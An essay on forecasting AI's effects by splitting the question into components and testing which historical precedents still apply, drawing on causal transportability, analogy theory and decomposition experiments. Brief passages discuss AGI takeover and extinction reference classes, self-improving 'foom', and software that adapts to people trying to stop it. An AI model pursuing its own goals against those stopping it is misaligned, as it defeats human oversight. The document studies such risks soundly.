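# Which parts of AI are new? Forecasting AI piece by piece from historical precedents

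## What does it mean to say that only part of AI is new?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. People who forecast its effects mostly reason from earlier cases such as electricity, the railways and the personal computer. Others reply that AI differs too much from these for any comparison to help. A third approach is to forecast separately each of the processes that will determine how AI turns out. Some of these processes, such as the way companies adopt new equipment, have long histories, and others may have none. This approach lets a forecaster use history only for the processes to which it still applies.

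### The terms, with a bridge

Suppose a city's engineers estimate that a new road bridge will cost £100 million. The design is ordinary except for the deck, which will be made of a composite that nobody has yet used in a bridge.

A precedent is a past case, or a group of past cases, used as a guide to a new one. In this example, the precedents are the bridges that other cities have built. The reference class is the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes a frequency or a typical outcome. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set or, for a quantity such as cost, how large it usually was. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, found that the final cost of 49 bridges averaged 1.32 times the estimate. On that base rate, the city should expect to pay £132 million.

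*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story that helps explain why 49 other bridges may be a better guide than engineers who know this one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's own expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years. Flyvbjerg calls the approach behind the first guess the inside view, which starts from the details of the project itself. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which starts from the results of comparable projects.

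But to judge whether a base rate still holds for an unusual bridge, a forecaster has to ask what produced it. A mechanism is a causal process that turns particular conditions into an outcome, as when falling prices lead to more purchases. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, the British finance ministry's rules for correcting optimistic estimates, puts the average past overrun for standard civil engineering at 44 percent. (The Treasury measures from an earlier stage of planning than Flyvbjerg and Bester do, which is probably one reason its figure is higher.) The guidance attributes 21 percent of that overrun to disputes and claims and 22 percent to environmental impact. Contractors will argue over payment whatever the deck is made of, so most of the base rate should carry over.

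That leaves the deck, which a forecaster can handle by decomposition. This means splitting a forecast into smaller questions, called components, judging each one and combining the answers. Say the deck accounts for £30 million of the estimate and everything else for £70 million. The Treasury's method for mixed projects is to give each part its own overrun rate and add up the results. With a 44 percent overrun, everything else comes to about £101 million. The deck, at the 66 percent that the Treasury gives for "non-standard" civil engineering, comes to about £50 million, which brings the total to about £151 million. If an untried composite belongs instead with "leading edge" development work, where the average overrun is 200 percent, the deck alone costs £90 million and the bridge £191 million. The total is still very uncertain, but mainly because of the deck, and two people who disagree about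 the composite can still agree on the other £101 million.

The city could instead have labelled the whole bridge unusual. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) does this for an imaginary project, which raises its estimated cost from £100 million to £166 million. But the Treasury's older guidance attributes only 9 percent of the overrun on non-standard civil engineering to the degree of innovation, against 35 percent to a poor business case. Even unusual projects seem to go over budget mostly for familiar reasons. Innovation and technology together account for a larger share, 35 percent, in equipment and development projects, where the purpose is to develop something new.

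### Two all-or-nothing answers, and one in pieces

One question about AI is whether, by 2036, it will do most of the paid work now done at a computer in the United States. Here, "most" means more than half of the paid hours that people in the United States spend at a computer in 2026. AI "does" the work if a person no longer carries it out, though a person may still set the goal and check the result.

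One view is that AI is like earlier technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to this view. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes their position as treating AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. A reading guide from Aalborg University adds that they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, which makes 2036 look early. The opposite view is that no precedent applies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, leans toward this view and stresses how large the changes from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) may be. Both sides hold more qualified views than these, but the simple versions matter for policy. According to the Aalborg guide, a government that thinks AI is normal can adapt its existing rules, while one that thinks AI is exceptional may need new institutions.

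Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This fairly describes the stalemate, and comparing AI as a whole with something else as a whole does little to break it.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff, illustrates the problem. It gathers reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across most mental tasks. Freitas-Groff concedes that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented" but looks for precedents anyway. When he compares AGI to the arrival of a much more intelligent species, his weighted average for the share of other species that die out is 6.7 percent. When he compares it to other things that people say could end humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases,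 the average chance of extinction over fifty years is about 0.005 percent. The first figure is more than a thousand times the second. Across all his classes and ways of weighting them, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which class a high or low estimate depends on. Both points seem right. But to explain why a new species is a better or worse comparison than an asteroid, we have to compare mechanisms rather than whole objects. We have to name the processes that AI shares with each, such as competing for resources or adapting to a defence.

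Claiming that no precedent applies creates a different problem. It is like refusing to price the £70 million of ordinary bridge because the deck is new. People who reject every precedent usually still forecast, but they rely on the inside view, which is how Kahneman's team arrived at its estimate of 18 to 30 months.

The piecewise answer asks of each mechanism whether it has a precedent. The question about office work splits into five components:

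- Ability: can AI systems do the work well enough, and cheaply enough, to stand in for a person? A precedent would be a measured trend that held for decades, such as Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, on which Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil built early forecasts of human-level AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts.
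- Investment: will companies and their lenders go on paying for chips, data centres and electricity? A precedent would be an earlier building boom that ran ahead of its returns, such as the British "railway mania" of the 1840s.
- Adoption: will employers buy the systems and rearrange the work around them? A precedent would be the time that offices took to reorganise around the personal computer, counted from the first useful products and not from the underlying discovery, since Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, treats invention, innovation and diffusion as separate stages.
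- Regulation: will lawmakers, courts and professional bodies allow it? A precedent would be the way governments dealt with cars or new medicines, including how long they took.
- Human control: can people direct, check and stop the systems well enough to leave the work to them? A precedent would be the autopilot or, if the systems behave more like staff than like machines, the ways in which employers supervise people whose work they cannot watch.

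Human control already looks different from the rest, because its two candidate precedents come from such different places.

### New object, new quantity, new mechanism

Nearly everything about AI is new in some sense, so the method needs a stricter test than newness.

A new object is a thing that did not exist before but works through familiar processes. Every bridge is a new object, and so is every AI product. This kind of newness is no reason to drop a precedent. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects that the people in charge have never attempted, because those are the projects people are most optimistic about. He admits that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

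A new quantity means the same mechanism runs faster or on a larger scale. If companies adopt AI the way they adopted spreadsheets, but in a third of the time, a forecaster can keep the precedent and change a number. This usually works, but it can go badly wrong, as it has with bridges.

In the 1840s British engineers spanned wide gaps by joining cast-iron beams end to end and bracing them with wrought iron. According to Henry Petroski's 2004 essay in American Scientist, the official who inspected the bridge over the River Dee in 1846 disliked this form of bracing but approved it because so many such bridges already stood. The Dee span, at almost 100 feet, was the longest of its type. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* reports that workers added five inches of ballast to the deck in May 1847, and the bridge gave way under the next train, killing five people. The most likely cause was a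 twisting instability in the girders. Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker later studied this collapse and others. According to Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle*, they found that for each type of bridge, some factor that was of secondary importance in the early examples grew more important as the bridges got larger.

London's Millennium footbridge had the same sort of trouble in 2000 and closed after three days. Walkers push slightly sideways as well as down, and footbridge designers had always ignored the sideways push because it had never mattered. On this bridge, the frequency of that push was close to the structure's natural frequency. When the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

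A little arithmetic shows why the old cases gave so little help. Suppose an outcome y depends on scale x like this:

y = x + 0.001x³

At x = 1 the second term contributes 0.1 percent of the total, and at x = 10 it contributes 9 percent, which ordinary scatter in the data could easily hide. A forecaster who has seen only cases up to 10 will draw a straight line and predict about 100 for x = 100, but the true value is 1,100. The process is the same at every size, but the precedents covered only a range in which one of its terms was too small to notice.

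A new mechanism is a causal process that operates in the present case but in none of the precedents being used. Suppose the composite deck slowly weakens in sunlight. Records of steel and concrete decks would contain no evidence of that, no matter how many were collected. When only a quantity moves outside the range of the precedents, the old cases still hold some evidence, even if faint, about what comes next. An engineer in 1846 could in principle have measured a slight twist in the shorter girders, and Engineers Ireland reports that warnings of new behaviour preceded the Dee collapse and several later ones. Therefore only a new mechanism removes a precedent outright, and only for the part of the forecast that the mechanism affects.

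The words "in use" matter in that definition. Aircraft makers have worked with composites for decades, so the city could use their records for the deck. Similarly, software that pursues a goal and adapts to the people trying to stop it would be new among office machines, but people already behave this way.

Some cases are hard to classify. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so AI systems that help build better AI systems might count as a new quantity. If AI systems did the whole job without people, that might count as a new mechanism. Much of the disagreement about AI is about cases like this one.

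### What the method needs

Keeping a precedent for one component while dropping it for another makes two demands.

The mechanisms that the forecaster keeps must work as they did before. Suppose that adoption used to take years because managers had to learn what the new machines could do and then redesign jobs around them. If AI systems did the redesigning, the old delay would no longer apply, even though the forecaster had marked only "ability" as new. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a paper on machine learning and causation, presents the hypothesis that small changes tend to affect only a few mechanisms, but it is doubtful that AI is a small change. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, uses diagrams to carry a finding from one population to another. When a mechanism in these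 diagrams has no mark, the analyst is assuming that it is the same in both populations. A forecaster who keeps a mechanism from a precedent is making a similar assumption and needs evidence for it.

The components must also be separable enough that estimates for each can be combined. If the composite deck turns out heavier than planned, the piers have to be bigger too, and the £101 million figure is no longer safe. The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose a "yes" for 2036 requires all five components to go a certain way, and a forecaster gives each an 80 percent chance of doing so. If the components are independent, the chance of a "yes" is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. But the same five judgements give an 80 percent chance if the components either all go the required way or all fail to, because a single leap in ability would attract investment, persuade employers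 and make regulators more lenient.

Some dependence is tolerable. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* notes that outcomes can depend on one another even when the mechanisms behind them are independent. For example, the size of a harvest depends on the rain, although soil and weather follow their own laws. A forecaster can handle this by asking the questions in order: how likely is the ability, how likely is the investment given the ability, how likely is adoption given both, and so on. Dependence becomes a problem when the questions have no clear order. That may be the case here, since investment pays for ability, ability drives adoption, and the revenue from adoption pays for the next round of investment.

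## When can a precedent be kept for one part and dropped for another?

A forecaster can keep a precedent for one component if the process that produced the old result still operates in that component, whatever else has changed. This is often hard to check. Philosophers have worked out which differences between two cases matter, and computer scientists have expressed part of the answer in algebra.

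### Which differences matter

In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the manufacturer of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains the court's reasoning that the manufacturer owed the customer reasonable care because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs had made a lift collapse. But the principle did not apply to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and knew about its defects.

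The ginger beer ruling depended on the victim's inability to see the danger. People in a lift cannot see the danger either, so the ruling applies to lifts too, even though a lift has far more in common with a crane than with a bottle of ginger beer.

The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out such comparisons as a table, with the old case in one column and the new case in the other. The rows show similarities and differences between the cases, and each column shows how the features of one case cause each other. Hesse used three terms that go back to a 1921 book by the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features we know the two cases share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of known features of the old case for which we don't know whether they also hold in the new one.

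The personal computer is one precedent for AI in offices. Employers pay for both in the hope of getting more work done, which is part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes an AI system's ability to draft a whole report from a one-line request. We don't yet know whether managers will again spend years redesigning jobs before the purchase pays off, so that question is part of the neutral analogy.

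We can't judge an analogy by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because some similarities weaken it. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars too. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But freezing temperatures make life harder, so this extra resemblance weakens the argument. The example contradicts John Stuart Mill's view that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable unless we know it to be irrelevant.

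Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected to the result, and that the new case not lack any essential feature of the old one. Her example of a failed analogy is the comparison of heat to a fluid, which helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. She argued that the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. This seems too strict, because the equations for heat flow and fluid flow still have the same form, so an engineer who only wants to know how heat spreads through a metal bar can keep using the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that which features are essential depends on what we want to infer.

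The philosopher Paul Bartha built his test around that point. The forecaster first explains how the shared features are linked to the predicted result in the old case. She then asks whether anything known about the new case breaks that link. Only a difference that breaks it, which Bartha calls a critical disanalogy, defeats the argument.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will spread slowly through office work because personal computers did, and that the delay with personal computers came from managers having to redesign jobs. AI systems are strikingly different in that they hold conversations, but that difference by itself doesn't undermine the inference. The inference would fail only if AI systems redesigned the jobs themselves. Even then, the forecaster could use the personal computer to predict something else, such as how falling prices bring in smaller firms. So the test applies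 to each inference separately, and a precedent can pass for only some of them.

Galileo used the Earth as a precedent when he argued that the moon has mountains and estimated their height. He saw points of light on the moon's dark side, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and knew that mountain tops on Earth catch the sun in the same way. The moon differs from the Earth in many respects, but his argument only needed light and shadow to work the same way in both places.

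The philosopher John Norton uses Galileo's case to argue that there is no general rule for good analogies, only local facts that justify particular ones. He may well be right, but Bartha's test still helps a forecaster decide which facts to look for. Its weakness is that an analogy passes as long as nobody knows of a critical difference, so the less we know about the new case, the more easily the analogy passes. For example, we do not know whether AI systems will redesign jobs.

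### Checking without already knowing the answer

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, addressed the problem of the unknown part in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about applying findings from one population to another. Suppose a chemical gives rats liver cancer and toxicologists want to know whether it does the same to people. They cannot test it on people, but they can trace the steps in the rat. The body absorbs the chemical, the liver converts it into another substance, that substance damages DNA, and the damaged cells grow into a tumour.

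Steel's method, comparative process tracing, is to compare the two populations only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that affects the result. If the toxicologists have good reason to think the substance damages DNA the same way in both species, they can skip that step and concentrate on the liver, perhaps by testing human liver cells in a dish.

The method has to avoid what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. The toxicologists can rely on the rats only if they know that the process works similarly in people, but if they already knew how it works in people, they would not need the rats. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott finds this literature useful for research on large language models, where many of the difficulties also concern how far a finding extends.

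Steel answers that partial knowledge can be enough. The toxicologists need to know something about human livers, but they don't need to know already whether the chemical causes cancer in people. Similarly, someone forecasting AI adoption could trace how an office took up the personal computer: a manager heard about it, got a budget approved, bought a few machines, redesigned some jobs and eventually needed fewer typists. Budget approval probably works much as it used to. The job redesign is the step to investigate, and a forecaster can study it in a few departments long before the result for the whole economy is known.

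This only partly escapes the circle. Evidence from a few departments may mislead if the process changes with scale, as it did with the bridges. Forecasters also need some way to know which steps are "likely to differ". Toxicologists have compared rats and people for many chemicals, so they have some idea of where to expect unexpected differences. Forecasters have no similar set of comparisons between economies with and without advanced AI. They can reasonably guess that budget approval will stay the same, but they have much less evidence for that guess.

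### Moving a probability from old cases to a new one

Bartha and Steel help a forecaster decide whether to keep a precedent. But a forecast usually also needs a probability, and computer scientists have contributed most to estimating it.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that the literature on generalizing from studies mainly lists "threats", or reasons a result might fail elsewhere. Listing threats looks prudent, but stating the assumptions that would permit a transfer invites criticism. Much of the argument over precedents for AI is similar, since it is always safe to say that AI might be different. Pearl and Bareinboim instead look for the conditions under which a result does carry over, which they call transportability.

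In the paper's main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can keep the Los Angeles result for each age group and change only how much each group counts, weighting it by the number of New Yorkers of that age.

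The same reasoning applies to forecasting AI adoption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past office technologies had a 70 percent chance of wide adoption within ten years if their prices fell fast and a 20 percent chance if prices fell slowly. Prices fell fast in 30 percent of the precedents. For AI, the forecaster thinks a fast fall is 90 percent likely.

The causal graph has an arrow from "price" to "adoption" and a small square with an arrow into "price". In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, a square marks a mechanism that may differ between the two populations, here the precedents and AI. This square means that AI prices may fall for different reasons, or more often, than prices did before. Leaving out a square for "adoption" means assuming that buyers respond to a given fall in price as they always have.

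Let z be the speed of the price fall (fast or slow) and y be wide adoption within ten years. P stands for probabilities among the precedents and P* for probabilities in the case of AI. Whatever AI is like, the chance of adoption is the chance at each speed, weighted by how likely that speed is:

P*(y) = Σ_z P*(y|z) P*(z)

The symbol Σ_z means "add up over all values of z". P*(y|z) is the chance of adoption with AI, given the speed of the price fall, and nobody has observed it. But if the adoption mechanism is unchanged, and nothing else makes y depend on what differs about AI once z is fixed, then P*(y|z) = P(y|z). The forecaster can therefore substitute the figure from the precedents:

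P*(y) = Σ_z P(y|z) P*(z)

With the old frequency of fast price falls, the forecast would have been 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. With the new one, it is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. The forecaster has dropped the precedents for prices, kept them for adoption, and ended up with a very different answer. (Pearl and Bareinboim write their formula for the effects of a treatment in an experiment, but they note that the method also helps in carrying over findings from observation.)

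The calculation assumes that buyers respond to prices as they did before, that no hidden factor drove both prices and adoption in the old cases, and that those cases include some fast price falls, since the 0.7 comes from them. If AI prices fall far faster than any price in the record, calling both falls "fast" hides a new quantity, the same kind of novelty that brought down the Dee bridge.

Suppose that governments strongly backed 30 percent of the old technologies, and that this backing both made prices fall fast and persuaded people to buy, while prices themselves had no effect on adoption. The records would look the same, with adoption at 0.7 where prices fell fast and 0.2 where they did not, so this hidden factor is easy to overlook. Now suppose AI prices fall fast because engineers have found cheaper ways to run the systems, while the chance of strong government backing is still 30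 percent. The right forecast is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, which is 0.35 again, so the expected fall in prices should not change it.

Pearl and Bareinboim give a medical example of this. Suppose the trial had recorded people's language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers have more of these skills only because they learn them younger, and ages in the two cities are the same, the researchers should make no adjustment. If the difference in skills reflects a real difference in age, they may need one. The data on skills, treatment and results are consistent with both explanations, so collecting more of the same data cannot show which is right. For AI, finding out why prices fell in the precedents we have may be more useful than adding precedents to the list.

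### What happens if buyers change too

So far the 0.7 and the 0.2 have stayed fixed. If AI changes how buyers respond to prices, the forecaster has to draw a second square, pointing into "adoption", and can no longer make the substitution. The table again uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter.

| What differs for AI | Chance of a fast price fall | Adoption if fast | Adoption if slow | Forecast |
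|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Prices only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Prices, and buyers distrust AI | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Prices, and AI redesigns the jobs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.87 |

If buyers are distrustful, the forecast ends up close to where it began, even though the forecaster was right about prices. Someone who updates only the prices would say 0.65, which is much further from the right answer than the original 0.35.

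The formula shows which doubts are worth investigating. Prices have only a 10 percent chance of falling slowly, so even if the 0.2 is completely wrong, the forecast must lie between 0.63 and 0.73. But if the 0.7 is completely wrong, the forecast could be anything from 0.02 to 0.92. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study how buyers behave when prices fall fast.

Unfortunately, changing the weights makes the forecast depend mostly on the precedents with fast price falls, where there is the least evidence. If only six of twenty precedents had fast price falls, a different outcome in one of those six would move the forecast by about 0.15. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this kind of sampling problem.

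A forecaster who doubts the adoption figures can still get a useful range from them. Suppose the forecaster is 80 percent confident that the figures still hold and has no idea how likely adoption is if they don't. The forecast must then lie between 0.52, if adoption is impossible when the figures don't hold, and 0.72, if it is certain.

Longer chains work in a similar way. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for a treatment that acts on the outcome partly through two intermediate steps, where the populations differ only in how the second step responds to the first. Researchers using the formula measure only that response in the new population and take every other link from the original study.

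At the opposite extreme, an analyst could point a square at every variable, which is the formal way to say that no precedent applies. The analyst would then have to work out the answer from observations of the new population alone, and for AI in 2036 those do not exist yet. Between the extremes, the analyst has to decide whether the populations' similarities outweigh their differences, which is how *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) frames the question.

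An analyst can't work out where to draw the squares from the mathematics. Pearl and Bareinboim say that the analyst must already know, at least roughly, where the populations may differ. This is a milder form of Steel's circle, because a forecaster who is unsure about a link can draw the square and see how much the answer depends on it.

### How weakly the parts must interact

These diagrams also cannot contain loops, such as the one that runs from investment in AI to ability to adoption and back to investment. A forecaster can remove the loop by giving each year its own variables, so that this year's revenue pays for next year's chips. But a forecast with five components and ten years then has fifty variables. In practice, the forecaster can keep the components separate only if the links between them are weak or slow.

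In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system with such links "nearly decomposable". His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

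Simon concluded that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperature has evened out across a room's cubicles, one thermometer is enough to work out how the room will affect the one next door.

Both conclusions would be useful for AI. Over a year or two, a forecaster might study how employers adopt the systems already on sale and treat their ability as fixed. Over a longer period, the adoption forecast would have to include ability, but perhaps only as a summary measure, such as the cost of getting an hour's work done to a given standard.

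Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs about five hundred. A forecaster who can check each component separately has a similar advantage over one who learns only whether the whole forecast came true.

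Simon admitted that near-decomposability is "a rather strong property" that very few conceivable systems have. But he thought it was common in nature and in the economy, where the price of a product depends mainly on a few other prices and some broad totals. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes his remark that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may largely escape our understanding. If so, the systems we understand well are a biased sample for judging how common near-decomposability is.

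Simon also found an exception in the economy, which was consumption. It has strong links to almost everything else, so he had to give it a special place in the analysis. The ability of AI systems may need the same treatment, since it affects investment, adoption, regulation and control.

It also matters how long the "short run" lasts. In the building, that depends on how slowly heat passes through the thick walls. If revenue from AI turned into better AI within months, a forecast for 2036 would be a long-run forecast, and the independence that Simon described would be gone well before then. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the further difficulty that near-decomposability fits poorly with nonlinear causes. In a nonlinear system, a link that looks weak today can become strong as conditions change, as the sideways push of walkers did on the Millennium Bridge.

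### Why "few things change" is an assumption

Weak links between the parts are not enough if AI changes the mechanisms themselves, so we also need to know how many of those mechanisms it will change.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning*, by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, hypothesizes that small changes in a system tend to affect only a few of its mechanisms. The paper calls this sparse mechanism shift and infers it from the principle that the mechanisms are independent modules. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

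Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations sit at different heights in the two countries, so the overall pattern of heights and temperatures differs. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both, so a rule that works from cause to effect, predicting temperature from altitude, should carry over fairly well from Austria to Switzerland. The reverse rule, which predicts altitude from temperature, also describes the Austrian data correctly, but it may not carry over because it depends partly on how many stations each country has at each height.

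This means a forecaster will see few changes only if the components match real mechanisms. The answer to "How does adoption respond to prices?" might carry over from earlier technologies. But "How fast were prices falling for the products that succeeded?" mixes several processes, so a change in any of them could alter the answer.

The hypothesis does not show that most of the old mechanisms will survive AI. Schölkopf and colleagues limit it to small changes and hedge it with "tend to" and "usually". *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) still calls it a hypothesis and explains its appeal by efficiency, since only the outdated part of a model would need fixing. This efficiency is a good reason to hope the hypothesis is true and to design software around it, but it is not evidence about any particular technology.

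Even if the hypothesis held for AI, forecasters could not use it to determine which mechanisms had changed. The 2024 paper describes a sparse change as one that affects some of the mechanisms but not all. With five components, there are 30 combinations in which at least one mechanism changes and at least one survives. Precedents could therefore be useless for as many as four of the five components.

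There is also reason to expect more disruption in an office than among weather stations. Air cools with altitude regardless of forecasts, but employers and regulators change their habits when they expect the world to change. That response to expectations is the core of the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasts based on past behaviour. The hypothesis is therefore best treated as a starting guess and checked for each component.

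### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much of this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Their main subject was "foom", a very rapid takeoff in which an AI system improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious possibility, and Hanson was sceptical.

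Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" replied to Yudkowsky. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be claiming that nothing in the past is similar enough to advanced AI for analogies to work, which would leave only "causal modeling". Hanson answered that analogies and causal models are two of many ways to reason with abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that keep the features that matter for a prediction and ignore the rest. He relied most on abstractions from research on economic growth, where many researchers had tried them on other cases.

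In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered that we shouldn't be surprised if two people who keep disagreeing have communicated less than they thought. In the comments, Hanson repeated that everything is new to us at some time, and that we make sense of new things with abstractions gathered from old ones.

Yudkowsky makes his complaint most clearly in a later remark, quoted in Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again*, where he calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He says there is no limit to the number of possible analogies and everyone has a different one. He mentions Perry Metzger's claim that there will be evolution as long as the laws of physics apply, so nature will remain "red in tooth and claw".

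Bartha's test supports Yudkowsky here. Bloody competition arises from creatures that reproduce with small inherited differences and compete for limited resources, not from the laws of physics alone. An AI system that could copy itself without errors, or redesign itself deliberately, might not meet all of these conditions. The similarity Metzger points to is real but too general to support the conclusion.

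Hanson's growth models do not necessarily fail in the same way, and he has a good reply. People can invent causal stories as easily as reference classes, and a story about self-improving AI has no record of correct predictions. Economists have at least had to fit their abstractions to cases they did not choose. A forecaster who rejects those abstractions because they fit imperfectly could be left with a story that nobody has tested.

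Yudkowsky's best answer is that a record of success covers only the conditions in which it was earned. In every economy that the growth researchers studied, human brains did the inventing, and those brains hardly changed. However often a model has worked while that factor stayed constant, its record does not show what happens when the factor starts to grow. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, Yudkowsky draws a square pointing into the mechanism that turns research into better technology, and Hanson leaves it out.

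The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Hanson could be right about how investors respond to profits or how firms compete, even if Yudkowsky is right about machines that do research. But Yudkowsky's square only removes the old estimate for that link, and he still needs a reason to expect a fast takeoff rather than a slow one. Hanson needs a reason to think that the old relationship holds when the researchers are machines. Steel would have told them both to examine that link directly, but in 2008 no AI system could do AI research.

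## Are forecasts more accurate when they are split into parts?

Splitting a question makes people far better at guessing very large, unfamiliar numbers, but it sometimes makes them worse at guessing smaller ones. Most forecasts about AI are probabilities, and the evidence that splitting helps with those is much weaker.

### Polaroid film and postcards

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the Wharton School questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the share of that film that was colour. Multiplying and dividing these guesses gave the final estimate.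 The people who split the questions into parts did not know the true answers.

The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the guess and the true value by the smaller, a measure later called the error ratio. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1.

In the first group of 50 students, the median error ratio for film was 21.1 with direct guesses and 2.1 with split ones. For pounds of tobacco produced, the ratios were 103.2 and 2.1. Splitting did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons across three groups and five questions, and worse in only one, by a trivial amount. It made little difference to guesses of the number of American families, which most students could guess fairly well without it.

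The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in to win a rock concert for their school. The answer was 66.5 million. In one group of students, splitting the question cut the median error ratio from 831 to 148, but the estimates were still too far off to be useful. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, admit that the original article misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, and that other papers cited this figure without questioning it.

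The students in the main experiment used splits that someone else had written, but people forecasting AI usually have to write their own. In a small side test, 11 students who wrote their own splits did worse on both questions than 11 who received ready-made ones. The differences were too small to rule out chance.

### When splitting makes things worse

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting an estimate into parts helps mainly with numbers too large for people to grasp intuitively. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The error ratios below are geometric means, a kind of average that suits ratios.

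| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
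| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. That is still large, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance.

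Splitting the question made estimates worse for three of the four small quantities, but only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically significant by itself. The split version of that question had people start from the population of the United States, which they typically misjudged by a factor of about two, and work down to a number in the thousands. A quarter of the direct guesses were above about 20,000 immigrants a year, while a quarter of the split guesses were above about 550,000.

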